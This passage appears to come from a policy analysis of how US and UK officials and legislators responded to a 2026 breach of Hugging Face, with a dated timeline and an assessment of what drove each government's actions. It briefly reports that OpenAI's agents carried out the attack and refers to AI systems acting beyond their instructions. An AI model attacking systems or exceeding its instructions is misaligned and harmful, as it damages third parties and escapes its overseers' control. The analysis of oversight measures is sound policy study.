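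The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day working period that ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting it commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The advisers are to examine risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last is closest to the problem the breach exposed.

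Congress can still question the people involved, though the choice of Clayton makes this awkward. As intelligence director, he answers mainly to the two intelligence committees, whose right to information covers intelligence activities. A task force that consults consumer groups and churches about AI doesn't fit easily into that category. The Senate had an early chance to ask Clayton about AI at his confirmation hearing on 15 July, but Hugging Face did not disclose the breach until the next day.

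### The senators' letter

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on 13 October. They wanted a national response built on standards, testing, auditing and "defensive AI", meaning the use of AI to protect systems from attack. Cantwell, of Washington state, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity and was a member of the Senate's AI working group in 2023.

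The senators asked NIST to work faster on standards for managing the risks of advanced AI. Its AI centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would need enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. The senators also wanted that centre, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test models independently for serious national security risks. Qualified private testers would add to what the government could do. The Senate Commerce Committee release presents this as a way for testing to keep pace with AI's development.

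These requests are more practical than a new name, and two of them directly address a weakness exposed that summer, when the public learned about the breach largely from the companies' own accounts. But Congress partly controls what the senators were asking the administration for, since its appropriations committees can give the AI centre a larger budget. Cantwell's position will also improve in January, when Democrats take over the Senate and she could become chair of the committee that oversees NIST.

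The White House had changed the language of the debate much faster than legislators had changed its substance. Two weeks after the order, a Democrat who had no part in it was already using the centre's new name in the letter, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

### The two sequences together

The table counts days from 9 July, when the attack began. Negative numbers mark events before it.

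| Date | Day | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **13 May 2026** | −57 | US legislators | 35 House members write to the national cyber director about flaws that AI finds |
| **2 June** | −37 | US executive | Trump signs an order on AI and cybersecurity |
| **9–13 July** | 0–4 | OpenAI's agents | The attack on Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | 7 | Hugging Face | Discloses the breach |
| **21 July** | 12 | OpenAI | Says its models were responsible |
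| **23 July** | 14 | US legislators | Unveil the "kill switch" bill |
| **10 August** | 32 | US legislators | Casar and colleagues send OpenAI 23 questions |
| **26 August** | 48 | OpenAI | Publishes its technical report |
| **4 September** | 57 | UK legislator | Onwurah writes to Narayan, with a deadline of 18 September |
| **7 September** | 60 | UK executive | Narayan's first statement |
| **16 September** | 69 | Legislators in both countries | Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, writes to Narayan; ten House members ask their leaders for urgent legislation |
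| **23 September** | 76 | UK executive | Narayan replies to Byrne without making a commitment |
| **29 September** | 82 | US executive | The "super intelligence" order and the companies' accord |
| **4 October** | 87 | US executive | Trump announces the task force |
| **12 October** | 95 | UK executive | Narayan's second statement |
| **13 October** | 96 | Legislators in both countries | The business committee's session; the Cantwell and Rounds letter |
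| **15 October** | 98 | US executive | The task force adopts its charter |
| **18 November** | 132 | UK legislators | The business committee publishes *Guardrails for growth* |
| **28 November** | 142 | US executive | Deadline for the draft definition |
| **18 January 2027** | 193 | UK executive | Reply to the committee due |
| **12 February 2027** | 218 | US executive | End of the task force's 120 days |

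The House caucus on AI safety, launched on 19 November, came too late to have influenced any of the executive actions that autumn.

### Three explanations

Legislators might have pushed the two governments into acting. If so, we would expect ministers and officials to have acted soon after members asked them to, and on the subjects members had raised. They might also have acted just before a hearing, to have something to show. Alternatively, the breach and the public alarm that followed might have been enough. In that case, we would expect both governments to have acted at about the same time, whatever their legislatures were doing, and to have dealt with runaway agents in particular. Or the executives may simply have carried on with what they already intended. Then there should be drafts or programmes from before 9 July, and the new measures should resemble older ones.

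The order of 2 June was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026) in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. The House members had sent their letter to the national cyber director only nine days before that leak. Officials are unlikely to have written and circulated an almost final order in nine days because of a letter from Congress. Although the order dealt with AI and cybersecurity, it was not a response to the breach either, which was still seven weeks away.

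No such draft has surfaced for the American measures of September and October, but their content looks like existing policy. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, said the government would not stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet issued with it, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), traced this approach to an AI Action Plan of July 2025. An accord that companies enter voluntarily fits the approach well, but the kill-switch bill does not.

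Public alarm seems to explain the timing in Washington better than the breach does. The breach alone did not produce an order or a task force in July or August, and both came after the public warnings by AI companies' employees in September. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described the renaming as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The task force's interest in model control suggests that the incidents also had some effect on its agenda.

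Some of those calls came from members of Congress, so legislative pressure cannot be ruled out. The White House may have wanted to look active to prevent a law. But a law was unlikely before the election, since Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before then. Cantwell and Rounds wrote nine days after Trump announced the task force. They could still have influenced what the task force examined, though a letter sent on a Tuesday left little time to change the agenda for Thursday's meeting.

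In London the evidence is more mixed. The programme to repair government systems began as pilots that had been running for months, so ministers would probably have extended it eventually anyway. The government was also already concerned about AISI's access to new models. But the plans for dealing with harmful agents look like a response to the incidents. When Narayan introduced them, he referred to his statement of 7 September and to the possibility of systems acting "beyond their instructions".

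The proposal on near misses is the strongest evidence that legislative pressure influenced the government. Onwurah asked about reporting requirements on 4 September. Later that month, the business committee published its questions for the AI companies, including one on compulsory incident reporting. On 23 September, Narayan replied to Byrne without committing the government to anything. Nineteen days later, the day before a hearing at which his officials would have to explain the government's position, he announced that ministers were considering near-miss reporting in the cyber bill and would discuss proposals with parliamentarians. We would expect this timing if the prospect of criticism made ministers act.

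There are other reasons for the date. The Commons usually breaks for the party conferences between mid-September and mid-October, so Narayan may have had few earlier days on which to make a statement. The bill was going through the Lords, and ministers who wanted to change it had to say so before it finished. The committee and the government were also responding to the same public alarm, and two bodies that react to the same news often act in the same week without either influencing the other.

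The government announced the later amendment on public services on 30 November, 12 days after the committee's report but only a few days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

The dates fit the view that public alarm was the main reason both governments acted when they did, and that most of what they announced came from their own plans. In Britain, committees may have influenced the timing of the October statement and added near-miss reporting to ministers' list. The evidence for a comparable effect in Washington is weak.

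The business committee could test its own influence by asking officials when they began work on near-miss reporting and the response plan for AI agents. If the first papers date from before July, the government was already working on them. Papers from late July or August would suggest that the breach prompted the work. If officials started only after the committee published its questions in September, MPs would have a much better claim to some of the credit.
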